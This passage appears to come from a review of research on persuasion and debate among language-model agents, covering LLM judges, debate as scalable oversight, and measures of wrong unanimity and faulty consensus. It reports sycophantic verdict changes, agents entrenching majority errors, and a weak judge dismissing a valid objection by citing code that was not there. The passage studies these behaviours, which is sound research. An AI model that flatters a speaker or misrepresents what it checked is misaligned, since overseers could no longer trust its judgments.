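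The stronger advocates kept most of their advantage when every advocate was given the original arguments. If GPT-5.1 had won mainly because it found better points, this should have narrowed its lead. The overall differences between advocates did shrink for 14 of the 20 judge set-ups, but none of the changes was statistically significant. The remaining advantage could come from style, or from choosing among the shared points and developing them better.

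A third test compared American and Irish cases, because the model judges have probably read much more American law. If substance matters, they should find it easier to tell good arguments from bad ones in the American cases, which would widen the gaps between advocates. The gaps were wider in the American cases in 34 of 40 comparisons, but the difference between jurisdictions was significant in only 13. With five cases from each jurisdiction, one or two unusual disputes could be responsible.

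Neither the number nor the variety of arguments explains much about which advocate the judges favoured. Five of the 20 judge set-ups, including all four versions of Qwen, significantly favoured the advocate with more arguments. Three significantly favoured the one with fewer, and the other 12 had no significant preference. Only three judges significantly favoured submissions that combined several types of argument.

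Judges favoured submissions whose main argument rested on the text of the law. When the main argument concerned the law's purpose instead, the odds of winning were about 35 per cent lower. But GPT-5.1 made purpose the main argument in 36 per cent of its submissions, compared with 55 to 66 per cent for the other advocates. The judges may have preferred GPT-5.1 for unrelated reasons, which would make textual arguments look stronger than they are.

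### Yielding to arguments without comparing them

A judge that is easily persuaded might be responding to the quality of the arguments, or might be persuaded by any argument. Suttle and Lillis distinguished these possibilities with two further tests. In one, they swapped the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, they had each judge decide a case without any arguments, then gave it a single argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite result.

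| Judge | Most persuasive advocate beats least persuasive (%) | Verdict changes when order changes (%) | Verdict changes after one opposing argument (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72 | 17 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 73 | 18 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90 | 16 | 76 |
| Magistral Small | 72 | 38 | 86 |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63 | 58 | 82 |

GPT-5 nano was persuaded by 82 per cent of the single arguments, but it distinguished less between the advocates than any other judge in the table. Its verdict also depended heavily on which side it read first. A judge that chose at random would change its verdict half the time when the order was reversed. DeepSeek-chat was persuaded by single arguments almost as often, but it strongly preferred some advocates to others and was much less sensitive to order.

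Some changes after a swap are random. When Magistral was given no arguments, it gave its most common verdict in a case only 71 per cent of the time. Two runs could therefore differ in up to 41 per cent of cases even if nothing in the prompt changed, so order may have had no effect on Magistral.

The context in which a judge reads an argument can also matter more than the argument's content. In the last column, the judge saw the opposing argument but not its own earlier decision. When the prompt also included that decision, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 55 per cent of cases, up from 11, while GPT-5.1's rate fell from 17 to 11 per cent. The same advocate wrote the arguments in both conditions, so differences in quality can't explain these changes.

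Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's behaviour to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user, because the argument arrived as a user's reply. This matters for debates between agents because a debating agent's prompt usually contains its own earlier answer. A high conversion rate there may show that the target agrees with whoever speaks to it, and the same target might be good at choosing between two arguments when it has no earlier answer to retract.

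### How people and models respond to the same reply

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compares models with people whose minds had changed. The data come from the Reddit forum where people invite others to change their view and publicly mark the replies that succeed. The researchers matched 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3, played the original poster and said whether each reply had changed their view.

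The models' answers matched the real outcomes only slightly better than chance, with kappas between 0.079 and 0.178. The models agreed with one another considerably more. The researchers then estimated how features of a reply related to its success. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the feature was associated with a higher chance of a changed mind.

| Feature of the reply | People | Models |
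|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to other pages | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Vocabulary different from the post's | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Assertive words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Bullet points or numbered lists | 1.06 (not significant) | 1.05 |
| "We", "our" and similar words | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |

Assertive wording was associated with success among people but not among models. The difference is small, and Chen and colleagues compared each figure with 1, not the two figures with each other. People and models differed more clearly on vocabulary. People more often changed their minds after replies that brought in new material, whereas models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post.

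The estimates for lists and bullet points are almost identical for people and models. Only the models' estimate was statistically significant, probably because the researchers pooled the judgments of eight models and so had far more data for them. The paper's introduction is inconsistent with this result, as it describes the models as insensitive to formatting.

Nobody rewrote the replies for this study, so the figures don't show that any feature changed anyone's mind. Longer replies were the most successful with both audiences, but they may also have contained more reasons. Someone who writes "certainly" may also have a better case. A test of assertiveness would add words like "certainly" to a random half of the replies and change nothing else.

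Chen and colleagues also asked the models to predict, as observers, whether a reply would change the poster's mind. All eight were harder to convince in this role than as participants. The size of the difference depended on the reply's textual features and the kinds of appeal it made. A style that works on a model judge may therefore fail with a debating agent, even if the same model plays both roles.

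People may like a style that models produce by default. In *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025), three older models wrote replies to posts from the same forum. Nearly all of these replies expressed trust in the poster, often opening with the phrase in the paper's title. Few of the human replies that had changed a poster's view did this. Yet in 83 per cent of comparisons, crowd workers thought the model's reply was more likely than the human one to change the poster's mind.

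These workers predicted someone else's reaction, and the texts they compared differed in much more than one phrase. The models combined several kinds of social appeal in each message, while most human replies used at most one. Dönmez and Falenska could have measured how much the opening phrase contributed by deleting it and asking again.

### Convincing readers and winning by the rules

Robinson and colleagues organised debates on British politics in which the speakers who impressed readers often did not win under formal rules. Thirteen students and nine versions of GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium debated how far the government should intervene in healthcare, immigration and welfare. Each model had three versions, one with the model by itself, one in which several agents prepared each reply, and one in which those agents also searched a collection of political arguments.

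For the readers' ranking, crowd workers compared pairs of four-turn excerpts from different debates and chose the more persuasive speaker. The models took the top nine places. For the logical ranking, a program tracked each speaker's claims, reasons and concessions. A speaker lost if they accepted the opponent's opening claim or withdrew their own. Otherwise, the debate was a draw.

A student came first in the logical ranking, and students took five of the top ten places. GPT-4o with search, which readers liked best, came 13th, and Grok 3 with search, which they liked second best, came 14th. Robinson and colleagues conclude that polished rhetoric doesn't reliably come with sound argument, and that search made replies more appealing but not more logical.

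The nine models ranked higher than the students on logic, with an average rank of 8 compared with about 14, and students took all of the last eight places. Robinson and colleagues ran no significance tests, covered only one topic, and had only some of the possible pairs debate each other.

The logical ranking doesn't fully measure logical quality, because nobody independently checked whether a speaker's premises supported its conclusion. In the debates between models, each model decided for itself whether it had made a concession that should end the debate. A model with bad arguments would therefore do well if it refused to concede, and a model that accepted a better argument would lose. GPT-4o with search may have reasoned worse than its rivals or just conceded more readily.

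## Checking whether the winning answer is the right one

An agent can win a debate with a false answer by impressing readers or refusing to concede. If the question has an answer key, researchers can check whether the winning answer is correct.

### Counting corrections and spoiled answers

On such questions, an agent can change from a wrong answer to the right one, from the right answer to a wrong one, or from one wrong answer to another. A conversion rate counts all three as persuasion. In this invented example, 1,000 agents answer multiple-choice questions before and after a debate:

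| First answer | Kept it | Changed to the right answer | Changed to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (600 agents) | 450 | – | 150 |
| Wrong (400 agents) | 120 | 200 | 80 |

Accuracy rises modestly, from 60 to 65 per cent, even though a quarter of the agents that started with the right answer gave it up. Only 200 of the 430 changes were corrections. A debate that corrected 50 answers and spoiled none would produce the same rise, so accuracy alone doesn't show how many right answers were lost.

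The effect on accuracy also depends on how many agents are right at the start, as in Tang and Lin's formula. If 800 agents had started with the right answer, the same rates of switching from wrong to right and from right to wrong would lower accuracy from 80 to 70 per cent. Debate can therefore raise accuracy on hard questions but lower it on easy ones, even if agents switch at the same rates on both.

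### Two models arguing about cause and effect

In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi and Forkert (2025) had two models debate the 10,112 yes-or-no questions of CLadder, a causal reasoning benchmark. The models were Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, both since superseded. One question asked whether talent affects effort, given that each affects a student's admission to an elite institution and that their correlation among admitted students is −0.66. DeepSeek answered yes because the correlation was substantial. Qwen3 replied that the correlation came from looking only at admitted students, among whom high talent makes up for low effort and vice versa. DeepSeek then changed its answer to no, which was correct.

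For each question, a program picked one model at random to answer first, and the other checked its reasoning. If the second model agreed, the debate ended. If it disagreed, the first could defend or revise its answer, and the second could then reply once more.

| Type of question | Qwen3, first → final accuracy (%) | DeepSeek-R1, first → final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 84.2 → 89.4 | 78.0 → 87.5 |
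| Which things go together | 93.8 → 96.2 | 90.7 → 94.6 |
| What an intervention would do | 89.8 → 93.5 | 77.3 → 89.1 |
| What would have happened otherwise | 71.5 → 80.4 | 67.9 → 80.0 |

If both models' final accuracies covered the same questions, they could differ only because of debates that ended in disagreement. Only 148 debates did, too few to explain the two-point gap, so each column probably covers just the debates that its model opened.

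Vamosi and Forkert report that debate corrected answers far more often than it spoiled them. The accuracies allow a rough estimate of the ratio for the last type of question, on which the models disagreed about a quarter of the time. When DeepSeek opened the debate, accuracy on these questions rose by 12 percentage points. If 25 of every 100 questions were in dispute, a net gain of 12 means that at most six or seven answers were spoiled, so debate corrected at least about 2.8 answers for each one it spoiled. The same calculation gives at least two corrections for each spoiled answer when Qwen3 opened. Both estimates assume that the models disagreed equally often whichever spoke first.

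DeepSeek yielded more often than Qwen3, which was better at defending its correct answers. This may be partly because DeepSeek often gave Qwen3 no argument to respond to. Of DeepSeek's 6,247 debate replies, 1,412 had 100 characters or fewer, and some were just "yes" or "no". Only 11 of Qwen3's 5,986 replies were that short. DeepSeek's private reasoning was about as long as Qwen3's, but the program passed only the final response to the opponent. Both models yielded more often to an opponent that stated higher confidence, though more confident opponents may have had better arguments.

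The exchange did more than replace the weaker model's answers with the stronger one's. Qwen3, the stronger model, answered 84 per cent of questions correctly on its own, while the debates that DeepSeek opened reached about 87 per cent accuracy. But Vamosi and Forkert did not run a reflection control, so some corrections might have happened without an opponent.

### Judges who hear two opposed sides

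Researchers can check a judge's verdict in a debate against the answer key. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about long stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. Model judges chose correctly in 76 per cent of cases and human judges in 88 per cent, compared with 48 and 60 per cent without help. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, as measured by how often they won, the judges became more accurate. Greater persuasiveness must therefore have helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent.

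Later that year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* that the benefit depended on the task. Debate helped model judges when the debaters had read a text that the judge had not. On tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. Stronger debaters again made judges more accurate, but by less than in the earlier study.

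In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal used newer models to return to tasks where the judge sees everything. A stronger model wrote a program or solved a logic puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In one condition, the stronger model defended its answer alone. In the debate condition, a second copy of the stronger model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the answer, giving reasons.

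The judge's verdicts were scored with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct answers and incorrect ones. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts for which the judge did its own checking.

| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Gain from adding the critic (points) | Judge did its own checking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100 |
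| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 91 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 98 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 53 |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. For example, one program had to construct a tree, a branching network of *n* points, whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. The program rejected totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without the critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the true minimum and gave an input on which the program failed. The judge then worked out that a tree of three points needs a total of at least 5, tried a total of 3, and rejected the program.

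In one failed case, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong result when *n* = 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, didn't compare the objection with the code and dismissed it by citing a special case that the code did not contain.

The critic's opening message was enough to produce the gains. When Elasky and colleagues removed all later replies, the judges in the three successful pairings gave the same verdict in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. Five pairings are too few to establish when debate works in general. The gain for the Qwen judge also shrank, but remained significant, when the researchers simplified its instructions.

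None of these results shows that persuasion leads a group of peers to the truth. In Khan and colleagues' debates, one debater defended the right answer to the end, and a skilful debater with the wrong answer faced an equally skilful opponent. When a peer gives up the right answer, it stops arguing for it, and the other agents see one more agent supporting the wrong one. In the original debate about machine keys, nobody argued for the right answer.

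### What unanimity is worth

Batra and colleagues compared the majority answer among three copies of a model before and after three rounds of debate. They also measured wrong unanimity, the share of questions on which all three copies ended with the same incorrect answer.

| Measure | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, debate minus first vote (points) | +1.2 | +0.5 (inconclusive) | +1.2 |
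| Wrong unanimity, debate minus reflection (points) | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |
| Unanimous endings from a 2–1 split that kept the first majority's answer (%) | 76 | 73 | 83 |

Debate thus improved accuracy by about one point at most. The causal-reasoning debates produced larger gains, but Vamosi and Forkert compared the outcome with one model's first answer, while Batra and colleagues compared it with a vote among three, which already removes some individual mistakes. The causal debates also paired two different models, which are less likely to share blind spots than copies of one model.

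The comparison leaves out questions on which any agent failed to give a readable answer. Including them would raise the apparent gain to about three points, but only because unreadable answers counted as wrong and were most common before the debate. Llama's average combines a rise in accuracy from 73.9 to 78.1 per cent on safety questions with a fall from 75.7 to 71.6 per cent on knowledge questions.

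Qwen's agents all agreed on a wrong answer 6.6 per cent of the time under reflection and 9.8 per cent under debate. For Llama's agents, the rate was 11.8 per cent under reflection and 19.2 per cent under debate. This matters to anyone who treats agreement as a sign that an answer is reliable. In a longer test with twelve rounds, Qwen's agents agreed on 84 per cent of questions after reflection and 99 per cent after debate, so debate removed nearly all the disagreement that could warn a user to check the answer.

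Opinions hardly changed in Qian's study, but in this one 94 to 99 per cent of initially divided groups were unanimous by the twelfth round under debate, compared with about 36 per cent under reflection.

The agreed answer was usually the one two of the three agents had given at the start, 73 per cent of the time for Llama and 83 per cent for Gemma. If each group had adopted the first answer of a randomly chosen member, the majority's answer would have won 67 per cent of the time. Llama's rate is barely distinguishable from that, so it is weak evidence of majority pressure, but Gemma's is clearly higher.

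Cases where the first majority was wrong give stronger evidence that debate entrenches mistakes. For both Qwen and Llama, 76 per cent of these debates ended with all three agents giving the majority's wrong answer. Without communication, this happened 54 per cent of the time for Qwen and 43 per cent for Llama.

### Counting independent voters

A majority vote corrects mistakes only if the voters make different ones. To measure how much three agents' mistakes coincide, Batra and colleagues score each answer as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then estimate the correlation ρ between the agents' scores. If ρ is 0, knowing that one agent is right doesn't help predict whether another is, while if ρ is 1, all three are always right or wrong together.

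The correlation can be converted into a number of independent voters. If each agent's score has variance *v*, the average of the three scores has variance *v*(1 + 2ρ)/3. The average for *n* independent agents would have variance *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

effective independent voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

With ρ = 0.25, three agents are equivalent to 3/1.5 = 2 independent voters. With ρ = 0.95, they are equivalent to 3/2.9, or about 1.03, so the second and third agents add almost nothing to the vote.

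On questions that initially divided the agents, twelve rounds of debate left between 1.02 and 1.07 effective voters, depending on the model, compared with between 1.70 and 2.10 after twelve rounds of reflection without communication. Even when they only reflected, the agents were not fully independent, as one would expect from copies of the same model.

A debate that goes well can also produce a low score. If one agent finds a proof and the other two check it and adopt the answer, all three will be right together, which raises the correlation and lowers the score. A group that always agrees scores exactly 1, as long as it is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The formula measures only how much the final vote adds, so we have to look at accuracy to tell whether the agents combined their knowledge before voting. In these experiments, accuracy hardly rose, so the agents gained little from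 the debate while losing independence. Agents running on different models might stay more independent.

### Looking for faults in the exchange

On questions without an answer key, such as the wedding quarrel, researchers can't count corrections, but they can look for signs that a group reached agreement in a suspect way. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) proposes four measures, each meant to detect a particular fault. Agents state their position in every round on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A model judge reads the debate so far and scores how well each agent justifies its position, from 0 to 1.

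| Fault | Measure | What the measure records |
|---|---|---|
| Dogmatism | Engagement | Average change in position, with each change multiplied by its justification score |
| Ignoring the others | Responsiveness | How often agents move closer to the others' average, weighted by justification |
| Domination | Influence asymmetry | How unevenly the agents share credit for drawing others towards their positions |
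| Premature convergence | Balance | Whether disagreement shrinks gradually and without reversals |

For influence asymmetry, the researchers calculate each agent's share *p* of the total influence. With *A* agents,

asymmetry = 1 − *H* / log *A*, where *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

The result is 0 if all agents have equal influence and 1 if one agent has all of it. For three agents with shares of 80, 10 and 10 per cent, it is about 0.42.

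Balance depends on the spread of positions, measured by their standard deviation in each round. If *C* is the total fall in spread, *M* the largest fall in a single round, *V* the number of times the spread changes direction and *T* the number of rounds, then

balance = (1 − *M*/*C*) × (1 − *V*/(*T* − 2))

Suppose three agents start at −2, 0 and 2, move to −1, 0 and 1 in the second round, and meet at 0 in the third. Half of the total fall in disagreement happens in each step, so balance is 0.5. If all three are at 2 in the second round and stay there, balance is 0. The measure doesn't distinguish pressure from a decisive argument, so a group that accepts a clear correction at once also scores 0.

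Pitre and colleagues first tested the measures by telling GPT-4o agents to commit particular faults. Engagement fell by 81 per cent when agents refused to change position, and responsiveness fell by 79 per cent when they ignored one another. Evenness of influence fell by 83 per cent when one agent dominated, and balance fell by 76 per cent when the agents converged early. These results show that the formulas work as intended, but a measure of changed positions would almost certainly fall when agents never change position.

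Agents told to agree without evidence were harder to detect. Responsiveness fell by only 31 per cent, probably because an agent that copies the group moves closer to it and so looks responsive. Only the justification score can reveal the copying, so the diagnosis depends on the model judge.

The researchers then compared the measures with human preferences. Their agents played city-planning stakeholders or American politicians, using GPT-4o, Qwen-2.5-14B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now superseded. For each subject, three annotators read 60 pairs of debates and chose the better discussion in each pair. Depending on the subject and models, the average of the four measures matched the majority's choice in 70 to 75 per cent of pairs. A model judge's overall score matched it in 56 to 63 per cent, and whether the agents had reached consensus matched it in 51 to 57 per cent, compared with 50 per cent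 for guessing.

The annotators had instructions to consider engagement, responsiveness, fairness of influence and coherence, which are nearly the same qualities the measures record. The agreement therefore shows that the measures roughly match how people apply those words. It doesn't show that people would choose the same debates by their own standards, or that those debates reach better conclusions.

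In a test on 100 MMLU-Pro questions, the average of the four measures had a rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.57 with whether the final answer was correct, compared with 0.17 to 0.20 for consensus. When the first majority was wrong, high-scoring debates recovered the right answer in 74 per cent of cases and low-scoring ones in 40 per cent. Some of this difference follows from how the measures are defined, because a group with a wrong majority can rarely recover unless agents change their answers, and such changes raise the engagement score. Accuracy levelled off or fell when some of the measures were very high, so they were poor targets to maximise.

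A group may need uneven influence if one member knows more than the others. Pitre and colleagues accept this for ordinary question-answering, and they gave their agents complementary roles to make equal influence more appropriate. Xu and colleagues found that teams were less accurate when the strong agent spoke last and had less influence. A high asymmetry score is therefore a reason to check whose answers the group is adopting and how often that agent is right.
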